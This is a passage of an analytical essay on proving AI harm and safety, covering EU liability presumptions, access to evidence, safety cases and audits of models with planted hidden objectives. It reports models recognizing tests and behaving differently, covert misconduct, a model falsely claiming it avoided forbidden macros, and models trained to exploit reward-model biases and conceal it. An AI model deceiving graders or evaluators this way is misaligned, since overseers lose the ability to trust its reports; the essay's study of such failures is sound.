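| Anyone, because the weights are public | The presumption is weakest, although cost and expertise may still be obstacles. |

Most commonly, the developer will probably disclose a report with an attribution graph and some interventions, and argue that the cause of harm is no longer difficult to prove. A court should be cautious, because the claimant can't see which other tests the developer ran. The choice of ablation alone can change a circuit's faithfulness score from 90 percent to 40 percent, so a selective report could mislead without containing a false statement.

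It is also unclear whether a court could order the developer to run the tools. The recitals extend disclosure to new documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying available evidence. Running a natural language autoencoder on the man's transcript goes further, since it produces evidence that didn't exist before. If courts read the rule narrowly, a developer that has never run such tools on its model would have no findings from them to disclose.

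*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a simpler system, a formula that Idaho used to set budgets for disabled people's care. The claimants asked for records of tests for accuracy and bias, but the state had never done any. The state's lawyers had also advised it to stop any testing while the case continued. The EU's presumptions give developers at least some reason to investigate, because developers can't rebut them by claiming ignorance.

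Better tools could hurt a claimant most when her expert gets access and finds nothing conclusive. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.6 probability of a defect, and the court ordinarily requires 0.9. She wins if the presumption applies and the developer can't rebut it, but loses on the same evidence if the judge decides that the tools have made proof feasible. To avoid this, judges should consider whether the tools produced a clear answer in the case before them, not just whether such tools exist.

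For now, the presumption should weaken only for a narrow group of claims. Current methods can sometimes show that a short answer depended on a particular intermediate step, but they can't establish why an agent acted as it did after several hours of work. Public weights also help claimants less than they might, because the European Union's directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Some claimants with the best access to a model may therefore have no claim under the directive against its developer.

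### Res ipsa loquitur

American courts have an older doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), that helps claimants who can't show exactly what went wrong. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and the court treated the fall itself as evidence of negligence. A claimant generally has to show that such accidents don't ordinarily happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident, and that the claimant didn't cause it. In most states a jury may then infer negligence, but doesn't have to.

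In *Ybarra*, where a patient woke from an operation with an unexplained injury, the court applied this doctrine generously, extending it to several doctors and nurses at once. Cen and colleagues describe the doctrine as relaxing the burden of production when direct evidence is unavailable and the defendant is better placed to explain what happened.

The bleach case doesn't fit it well. Models give wrong answers even when their developers take care, so a dangerous answer doesn't imply carelessness the way a falling barrel does. The man also wrote the prompt, so the developer didn't control everything that produced the answer. American product liability law allows a similar inference without negligence. A jury can infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, as long as other causes weren't solely responsible. That rule would suit him better, and he could answer the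 argument about his prompt by removing the columnist instruction and asking again.

The EU's rule on excessive difficulty depends on how hard the proof is, while *res ipsa loquitur* depends mainly on what kind of accident occurred. Better interpretability wouldn't automatically remove the American inference. It could even strengthen that inference if researchers traced many failures and found that some kinds seldom occur without careless training. But if a claimant can fully explain an accident, the jury has nothing left to infer, and some courts then refuse to apply the doctrine. Judges might also become less sympathetic to a claimant who had access to the tools and didn't use them. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Schaffer*, where the parents' access to records and an independent expert counted against shifting the burden.

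### The privatization of proof

All of this assumes that the claimant can get the evidence. Cen and colleagues use "privatization of proof" for a situation in which a private party controls the evidence and can demand a justification for access while withholding the information needed to give one. The court won't order access to the system until the claimant shows why he needs it, which he can't do without information about the system.

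Cen and colleagues' best-documented example is TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Defendants in criminal cases have often asked for its source code to challenge its results. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. They conclude that the legal test for admitting scientific evidence made little difference. They may be right, but only four of the cases came under the *Daubert* standard, and the code was disclosed in one of those, which is too small a sample to settle the question.

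Two of the cases reached opposite results on similar requests. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused the defense access to a program's code. It reasoned that the defense expert already understood the program's method from patents and published articles, which weakened her claim to need the code. The court also relied on validation studies, most of which came from the program's developer.

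In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of a DNA analysis program's source code. The program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that supported it, and the court concluded that such studies couldn't justify refusing an independent check. The defense could also point to an audit of the source code of FST, a rival program. The audit had found that FST left out some of the DNA data, which nobody could have learned from its documentation, and researchers later showed that this omission overstated the likelihood of guilt. The auditors had the code only because a federal court had ordered its disclosure in an earlier case.

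The defense in *Pickett* got around this circular problem by using evidence about a different system. A claimant against an AI developer could try the same approach by citing research on open models or another developer's published investigation. Anthropic's reversal on Mythos 5 is useful to such a claimant because it shows that a transcript with full reasoning can support the wrong diagnosis.

Restrictive terms can also make an offer of access nearly useless. TrueAllele's maker had proposed that the defense expert inspect the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with no electronic devices and only handwritten notes. A breach would have brought automatic liability of $1 million. The *Pickett* court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible.

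Source code would be much less useful for a language model, whose behavior depends mostly on its weights. Even for simpler systems, code may not be enough. When Houston teachers challenged the software that scored their performance, their expert saw a good deal of the code but couldn't reproduce any of the scores, because each one depended on data about other teachers and their students.

No party obtained a neural network's weights or activations in any of the cases that Cen and colleagues tabulate. The fullest disclosure came in the Idaho lawsuit, where the claimants received the training data and the weight of every variable, but the system in that case was a fairly simple statistical formula. The survey started from prominent cases, and many rulings on access never appear in published opinions, so it could have missed some cases.

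Recent disputes over more complex models have mostly concerned data and documents. In the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, the court ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another copyright case, authors obtained some of the data that Meta had used for fine-tuning. Patients are suing UnitedHealth over a model that predicts how much care they need. They obtained documents about its development, but not its data, rules or source code. These rulings suggest that a request for a model's activations would be unfamiliar, and the claimant's expert would then have to persuade the judge that the method for reading them is reliable.

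### A test for access

Cen and colleagues propose that courts decide requests for access in three steps. First, the court compares what each side has, including the model, data, expertise, and computing power. The request fails if the claimant can already prove his claim, or if he couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has.

In the second step, the court compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of his claim. The request passes if

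(benefit of requested access) / (risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of baseline access) / (risk of baseline access)

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access himself. The risk is what the developer could lose, adjusted for how likely the loss is.

The man's baseline might be permission to send prompts to the exact version of the model that answered him. Suppose equivalent access would cost him $100,000, and granting his request would put $5,000 of the developer's money at risk. The baseline ratio is then 20. A full copy of the weights might cost $500 million to replace. If a leak would cost the developer $10 billion and has a 1 percent chance, the risk is $100 million. The ratio is 5, which is below the baseline, so that request fails. Letting his expert run experiments on the developer's machines might have a benefit of $1 million and a risk of $20,000.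 That ratio is 50, so this request passes. These figures are invented, but the result for the weights matches what Cen and colleagues expect in their copyright example, where such a request would probably fail.

In the third step, the developer may offer a substitute that is equally useful to the claimant and has at least as good a ratio. If the developer offers to run the experiments itself, the substitute is equivalent only if the man's expert can choose the interventions and see every result. A developer that values secrecy above all could instead accept an adverse inference, which allows the court to draw unfavorable conclusions from the missing evidence.

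The formula measures the benefit of access by what it would cost to replace, so requests for expensive things score higher whether or not they would help prove the claim. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out the chance of proving the claim, because nobody can know that chance in advance, and they rely on the third step to keep access to a minimum. Courts would also have little basis for estimating the chance of a leak.

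For interpretability, the first step is the more serious problem. A claimant gets nothing if he couldn't prove his claim even with the developer's access. Today that rule would defeat many requests to examine long agentic runs, since developers can't establish a model's motive in such runs either. With better tools, more of these requests would succeed. But a judge often can't tell beforehand whether an examination will work. Anthropic didn't know what its reruns would show until it had done them, and a court that had required certainty beforehand would have had only the July diagnosis. It would be fairer to require only a reasonable prospect of an answer.

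### What to keep for a later examination

Internal evidence is available only if somebody has kept what is needed to produce it. An expert who wanted to reconstruct the man's answer would need most of the following:

- **The weights** of the exact version that answered him, with the software that ran it. A model that the developer has since updated under the same name may behave differently.
- **The exact input**, including the developer's hidden instructions, earlier messages, uploaded files, results from tools, and any summary that replaced part of the conversation.
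- **The sampling settings**, including the temperature and, if possible, the random numbers, which allow an exact replay.
- **The full output**, including reasoning text that the user never saw and any action by a filter outside the model.
- **Training records and saved earlier versions**, if the claim concerns a decision in training.
- **The interpretability tools** built for that version. A natural language autoencoder trained on one model won't necessarily work on another.

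The activations are not on the list because an expert can recompute them from the weights and the input, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Storing them would also take far more space. In a model with 100 layers and 16,000 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, the activations take up 3.2 megabytes for one token and 32 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up about 2 terabytes at the same precision, but one copy can be used in every user's dispute.

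Past cases suggest that companies and agencies may not keep the evidence a claimant later needs. Nearly a year after suing, the *New York Times* and other newspapers learned that OpenAI had not been preserving ChatGPT's output logs. Every day, Canadian immigration officials deleted the spreadsheets behind their visa decisions, so an applicant who challenged a refusal could not have obtained them even if the court had found them relevant. OpenAI preserved the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, but encrypted and deactivated it, so METR's investigators couldn't query it.

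OpenAI objected to preserving the logs partly on privacy grounds, and people who delete a conversation expect it to be gone. A developer could reduce the conflict between privacy and preserving evidence by keeping the weights of every released version and letting users save a sealed record of a conversation, with its settings and model version. The man could then hand over his own record without the developer having to store everyone else's.

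Under the EU directive, a claimant generally has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product entered the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A developer might therefore need to keep a model runnable long after retiring it.

The directive is weaker against a developer that deletes a model than against one that refuses to disclose evidence about it. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that erased a model before anyone sued could argue that it has not failed to disclose anything. The claimant would then have to rely on the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, and the missing model would be a good argument that he qualifies. But he would still have to show that a defect was likely, without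 being able to ask the model his question again.

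## Proving a model safe before release

The man's lawyer at least knows which answer has to be explained. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot has to prove that no prompt people might write will lead the model to give dangerous advice, such as mixing bleach with vinegar.

Nobody can test every prompt, because even a 20-token prompt can take 10^100 forms with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The company can test a sample. If it asks n questions and never gets a dangerous answer, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. After a million safe answers, that limit is about 3 in a million, so if users ask 100 million household questions a month, about 300 of the answers could still be dangerous. The limit also holds only for questions like those in the sample. If the testers never asked for a 1950s columnist, their million answers reveal little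 about how the model responds when a user does.

White-box evidence is attractive here because a single mechanism can affect the answers to millions of prompts. If engineers could show that a model contained nothing capable of producing such advice, that evidence would cover prompts nobody has written yet. No current method comes close to showing this for a large language model. Even for a single short answer, researchers can't yet rule out internal contributions beyond those they have identified.

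### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case starts with a top-level claim, such as that a model is safe enough for use inside one company. It divides this claim into smaller ones, gives an argument for each and supports the arguments with evidence. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the conclusion if justified.

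Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main claim is that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. The evidence for the model's limits comes from behavioral tests on stand-in tasks.

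Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on this safety case for three months. Their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises the company for publishing it but identifies serious gaps. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm or made clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also pointed out that the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve, so the safety case should specify what would invalidate it.

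The reviewers' most damaging objection is that a disaster may require less stealth than Google DeepMind assumed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a mistaken software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both happened without any stealth, because ordinary checks let one bad change through. Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm, but the estimated cost of the CrowdStrike crash is above it. Interpretability would not have fixed this problem, because Google DeepMind could have understood Gemini's activations perfectly and still been wrong about how much stealth a disaster requires.

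More broadly, Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for calling a model safe because they tested it and found no problems. In aerospace, they write, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument. By that standard, a safety case for Mythos 5 would have had to justify leaving out the training exercises on accepting failure, a decision Anthropic now considers a mistake. A reviewer could have questioned that decision before release without reading any activations.

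The comparison with aerospace is limited. Engineers know how a jet engine works because they designed its parts, but nobody designed the mechanisms inside a language model. Even a complete record of training decisions wouldn't explain those mechanisms, though interpretability might eventually explain some of them.

A company can also have a safety case that nobody there really understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that companies work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write their documents. They propose that whoever approves a release should have to show she can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what follows from it, and should list what she doesn't understand. They devised tests of this understanding for a fictional robotics company but have not yet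 tried them on anyone. This rule would be useful for interpretability evidence, because an executive could easily mistake a readable description of activations for knowledge of what the model was doing.

### Where white-box evidence would fit

A safety case could use white-box evidence to support several kinds of claim.

| Claim | Behavioral evidence | What white-box evidence could add |
|---|---|---|
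| The model lacks a dangerous ability. | It fails tests of that ability. | Signs that it is failing on purpose |
| The model acts in use as it does in tests. | Rates of misconduct are similar in tests and in real conversations. | Signs that it recognizes tests, and its conduct when engineers suppress that recognition |
| The model has no hidden objective. | Auditors question it and find none. | A search of its activations for signs of one |
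| The developer will catch misconduct after release. | Monitoring software catches staged misconduct. | Probes that check activations while the model runs |

The claim that a model has no hidden objectives is the hardest to support, because it is entirely about absence. A monitoring probe can miss some misconduct and still be useful, as long as the safety case doesn't depend on it alone.

### Who has to prove safety now

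The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes Article 55 as requiring these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

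Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out the Code's commitments. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether a model meets them and use the result to decide whether to release it. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a report on the model and its risks.

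The developer therefore has something like a burden of production, since it has to assemble evidence before anyone complains. It has much less of a burden of persuasion, because the Code calls for a report rather than an application for approval, so before release the company mainly has to convince itself. Signing the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, and the AI Office can disagree later, but people may already be using the model by then.

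The Code is stricter with developers that want to skip a step. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is already "proven comparably safe" or reasonable efforts to find evaluators fail. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also often requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones.

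This wording allows research progress to change a developer's duties without any change in the law. Suppose interpretability tools became the accepted way to check a model for deception. A signatory that used only behavioral tests might then have to rule out the risk conclusively, which is nearly impossible because it requires proving that deception is absent. It isn't clear that any current interpretability tool is accepted for this purpose.

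The Code lists activations among the things that evaluators may need to see. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators should get activations by default whenever they can reasonably suspect that a model recognizes tests or is underperforming on purpose. It also wants outside evaluators to have functionally the same access as a developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but its reasoning is sound, since outsiders can't check a company's white-box results unless they can repeat the tests.

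In May 2026, Apollo wrote that outside evaluators' access to models was voluntary and that several companies let some organizations test models before release. It said unreliable tests could undermine the aims of American laws, including California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to assess risks, and New York's RAISE Act. It suggested that the federal government could set evaluation standards for the AI it buys for high-stakes uses.

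Developers have also made their own rules. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute lists risk frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in theirs. A company that promises to make a safety case before release accepts a burden of proof, but it also sets the standard of proof and can revise the promise. Google DeepMind's framework was already in its third version. METR has provided some outside scrutiny by reviewing Anthropic's published risk reports.

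Companies that build products on someone else's model are in a weaker position. Barrett and colleagues note that developers don't currently give customers a safety case for the model itself. A robot maker that uses an AI model to write its software may therefore have to prove its robots safe without the evidence it needs about the model.

### Models that recognize tests

Behavioral tests support a release only if the model will act the same way in use. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have written, while being tested, that they might be in a test. Suspecting this can change what a model does. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the model's rate of covert misconduct from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The researchers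 didn't need the model's activations for this, but they did need to edit its reasoning, which an ordinary user can't do.

Developers now also look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so, and they report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probes and a tool that describes activations in prose. Apollo cites resulting rates of 6.5 percent for unwritten awareness of a test and 0.8 percent for written awareness.

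Anthropic has also published figures from natural language autoencoders (NLAs). On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the NLA's descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16 percent of the time, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark and under 1 percent in real conversations.

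These rates, too, are useful only for comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their automated grader by hand. Two of them graded 186 descriptions and agreed with it 97 percent of the time. This tests the accuracy of the grading, not whether the descriptions are true. The two ordinary coding sessions that the grader flagged were conversations about designing evaluations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA over the simpler method of asking the model afterward whether it had been in a test. The model may lie, and it can also draw on the whole transcript when it answers and notice clues that it had not put together at the time.

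Suppressing a model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides more useful evidence than measuring it, because it shows how the model acts when it is less likely to think it's being tested. Similar experiments on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also somewhat increased certain kinds of misaligned behavior.

NLAs have also produced evidence that models reason about how their work will be graded. During training, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. It used one anyway and added a line to the program stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions characterized the line as an attempt to mislead a grader, which nothing in the model's written output mentioned. The program proves that the line was false, but the claim that the model meant to mislead a grader depends on the NLA, so a safety case would need other evidence for it.

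How much test awareness weakens a safety case depends on which tests the model recognizes. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests and appears to have recognized 160 of them. If the developer discards those 160, the upper limit on the rate of misconduct rises only from 0.30 to 0.36 percent. But the 160 may be the tests in which the model could have done serious harm, since those tend to look the most staged. The other 840 would then provide little evidence about serious harm. Developers should therefore report awareness separately for each kind of test, not as a single average.

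### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can test an audit by running it on a model in which they have planted a flaw. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to work out what was wrong with it. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score an AI model's answers during training.

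Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used this model in experiments, describe how it was trained. The first stage used documents about an invented Oxford University study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

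Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some teams used interpretability tools productively. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success on this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not get. Unlike an auditor examining a new model, the teams also knew there was a flaw to find.

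Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents repeat the audit with various tools. Agents with an NLA sometimes identified the objective without seeing the training data, but they usually failed. The technology site Noqta (2026) gives their success rate as 12 to 15 percent, compared with under 3 percent for the baselines. In a typical success, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that the model had added chocolate, and read NLA descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

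The researchers also knew from earlier work where to look. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where that work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model by chatting with it, usually using one additional tool as well, and made ten guesses about its behavior. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

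| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box and used a second AI model to write varied prompts. White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering toward honesty hurt performance partly because models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

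This result seriously challenges the assumption that white-box evidence is better by default, but it isn't conclusive. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and often used helpful evidence poorly. In one group of models, SAE features raised its success at detecting a hidden skepticism about AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though supplying varied passages did better, at 15 in 16. In a different exercise, black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

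AuditBench also doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model, which a regulator would need to know. Every model in it has a planted behavior, so the results show only how often an auditor catches a flaw that exists.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 10 percent of new models have a hidden flaw. An audit catches 75 percent of the flaws and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models. For 1,000 new models, the results would be:

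| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Sound models | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

After an alarm, the probability of a flaw is 75/120, or 62.5 percent. After a clean result, it is 25/880, or 2.8 percent. Both results are informative, but only an alarm gives the developer something specific to investigate. The developer can try to reproduce the misconduct or search the training data, as Anthropic did when Claude answered English prompts in Russian, until it is almost certain whether the model is flawed.

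The 2.8 percent figure also holds only if real flaws are as easy to catch as planted ones. If real flaws are unlike the planted ones and the audit catches only 25 percent of them, 75 of the 100 flawed models pass. The probability of a flaw after a clean result is then 75/930, or 8.1 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent the auditor started with. She can't tell from a clean result whether the 2.8 or the 8.1 percent applies.

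A demanding standard of proof requires an audit that misses few flaws. For a clean result to bring the probability of a flaw below 1 percent, the audit would have to catch more than 91 percent of flaws. To bring that probability below 0.1 percent, the audit would have to catch more than 99 percent. With current tools, showing that a model has a flaw is therefore much easier than certifying that it has none.

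There are exceptions, because mathematicians can sometimes prove a claim of absence about a small model. Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and calculates

output = 3 × max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, y)

The first term can't exceed 3 and the second can't add anything, so the output never exceeds 3, whatever the input. No number of tests could prove this, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. But the simplest version of the method becomes useless on large models, because the range it calculates is usually wider than the true one and the excess grows from layer to layer. If it doubled at each of 80 layers, the final range would be about 10^24 times too wide. A proof also needs an exact definition of the forbidden output, and nobody has one for "dangerous advice".

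A developer may do better to prove properties of the software around the model. If Anthropic had proved that the test environment for Mythos 5 had no route to the internet, it would have mattered much less whether the model treated the internet as real.

### Can interpretability become a safety test?

Amodei wants researchers to develop something like a brain scan for AI models, which would probably reveal weaknesses that users could exploit, as well as tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei argues that a model's behavior is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive, much as you can't identify a terrorist by asking. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. That would be a major achievement, but an audit that catches 75 percent of flaws catches most of them and would still leave the 2.8 percent in the example above.

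Amodei didn't want the law to require such scans yet, because it wasn't clear what companies should be required to do. In his essay, he instead supported a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability to test models before release. Companies would bear a burden of production but not a burden of persuasion, meaning they wouldn't have to prove their models safe. This seems reasonable while nobody knows how often the tools are wrong.

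AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) rejects the goal of tracing a model's behavior to particular neurons and circuits. It compares models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything, including rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The essay adds that more than a decade of research had produced almost no practical benefit. In one example, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled a single task, and those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

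The point about rare cases is a strong objection to using a short explanation as proof of safety. It is a much weaker objection to using interpretability to find flaws, because an explanation can leave out most of a model and still reveal a flaw. The judgment about practical returns is also dated, because NLAs have since helped Anthropic find faulty training data. The essay doesn't reject all white-box evidence, since it recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control a model, which requires access to the model's internals.

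Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, once thought interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now doubts it, partly because it is hard to prove a negative. An auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90 percent of a model, or even 99.99 percent, would be enough. Nanda thinks behavioral tests have equally serious problems, and he recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. Interpretability would be one of them, useful for monitoring that takes little compute, for improving behavioral tests and for suggesting explanations of strange behavior.

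A layer adds more if it catches flaws that the others miss. Suppose a developer runs two audits like the one in the example, and each misses 25 percent of flaws independently of the other. About 6 percent of flawed models would pass both, and two clean results would leave a 0.8 percent chance of a flaw. If both audits always gave the same result, the chance would still be 2.8 percent. A white-box tool could therefore be worth adding even if it catches fewer flaws than the best black-box tool, provided it catches different ones. The average success rates in AuditBench don't show whether it does.

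*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to the view that neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts argues that because people built these networks and they are closed systems, they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. But Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, concedes that the field had no success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behavior, and as far as the public knows, nobody used its internal mechanisms to find or fix the problem.

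Potts also argues that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risk should rely on a huge amount of adversarial behavioral testing in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. Some models recognize when they are being tested, which suggests that the tests may already be starting to fail.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could count as a way of evaluating models if its claims met three scientific standards. An experiment must be able to prove a claim wrong, other researchers must be able to reproduce it, and it must predict what the model will do in new situations. They grade four families of methods:

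| Method | Can be proved wrong | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models built to reason through labeled concepts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The grades are broad judgments, and the table doesn't cover NLAs or attribution graphs, but the standards are sensible for a safety case.

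Prediction matters most before release. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine *el doctor*. Researchers find a neuron that seems responsible, but if every doctor in their examples is a man, they can't tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Only if it responds to doctors would it mean that the model assumes a person's gender from their profession. The two explanations predict different results for sentences the researchers haven't tried, such as ones about female doctors.

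A developer could use the same approach on the bleach problem. Suppose its engineers believe that any old-fashioned persona suppresses safety warnings. They could predict that the model would also recommend the mixture when playing a Victorian housekeeper or a 1930s farmer, and test this before a user does. If they are right, they have found a broader flaw and can try to fix it, and if not, they know that their explanation needs work. Either way, they would have tested prompts that might not otherwise have occurred to them, although they still couldn't certify that no other prompt would produce the same advice.

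## Arguments for and against moving the burden of proof

A developer can't certify that no prompt will lead its chatbot to recommend a poisonous mixture, and a user who followed such advice can't show what happened inside the model. Lawmakers still have to decide who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a case. Legal economists would have them ask who can get the evidence most cheaply, which kind of wrong decision does more damage, and what the rule will encourage people to do before any dispute begins.

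### The cost of evidence

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, analyze the burden of production as a way to limit what the parties spend. In their model, both parties know what the evidence shows, and the court sees either all of it or none. The party with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favorable, and the other party never has to present anything. To keep the expected cost down, a court should put the burden on the claimant when

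probability of a defect × claimant's cost < probability of no defect × developer's cost

Suppose the man would have to spend $200,000 to get access to the model and have an expert examine it, while the developer could do the same work for $10,000. Under this rule, he should bear the burden of production only if the probability of a defect is below about 5 percent. If a court order and shared tools cut his cost to $20,000, the threshold would rise to about 33 percent. If better tools halved both parties' costs, it would stay at about 5 percent, because only the ratio of the costs matters. Progress in interpretability is therefore a reason to move the burden of production only if it reduces one party's costs by a larger proportion than the other's.

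Hay and Spier also explain that claimants usually bear this burden because most people obey the law most of the time. If defendants comply in 90 percent of cases and claimants' costs are 50 percent higher than defendants', the claimant should still bear the burden unless the facts already before the court are more than six times as likely after a violation as without one. A model's advice to make chlorine gas might meet that threshold if the question is whether the model was defective. It is less likely to do so if the question is whether the developer was careless, since careful developers' models also give bad answers.

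If a judge knows that a developer has conclusive evidence and would have presented it if it were favorable, she can infer from the developer's silence that the evidence is unfavorable, however high the standard of proof. This reasoning works only if the developer knows what the evidence shows. A developer that refuses to rerun the man's prompt without the columnist instruction is probably avoiding a result it can predict. But if a developer can't explain why an agent deleted a file after six hours of work, it may simply not know, and its silence is much weaker evidence.

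### The cost of each mistake

A doctor considering surgery asks whether the patient more likely than not has the disease, but also weighs how much the operation would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one. Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or a nuclear plant, call for the same reasoning.

For a new model, let p be the probability that it is dangerous, C1 the cost of wrongly blocking a safe model and C2 the cost of wrongly releasing a dangerous one. Blocking the model has the lower expected cost when

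p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which is the same as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If releasing a dangerous model and withholding a safe one are equally harmful, a regulator should withhold a model when the probability of danger exceeds 50 percent. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The regulator should then withhold the model even after the clean audit, which left a 2.8 percent chance of a flaw.

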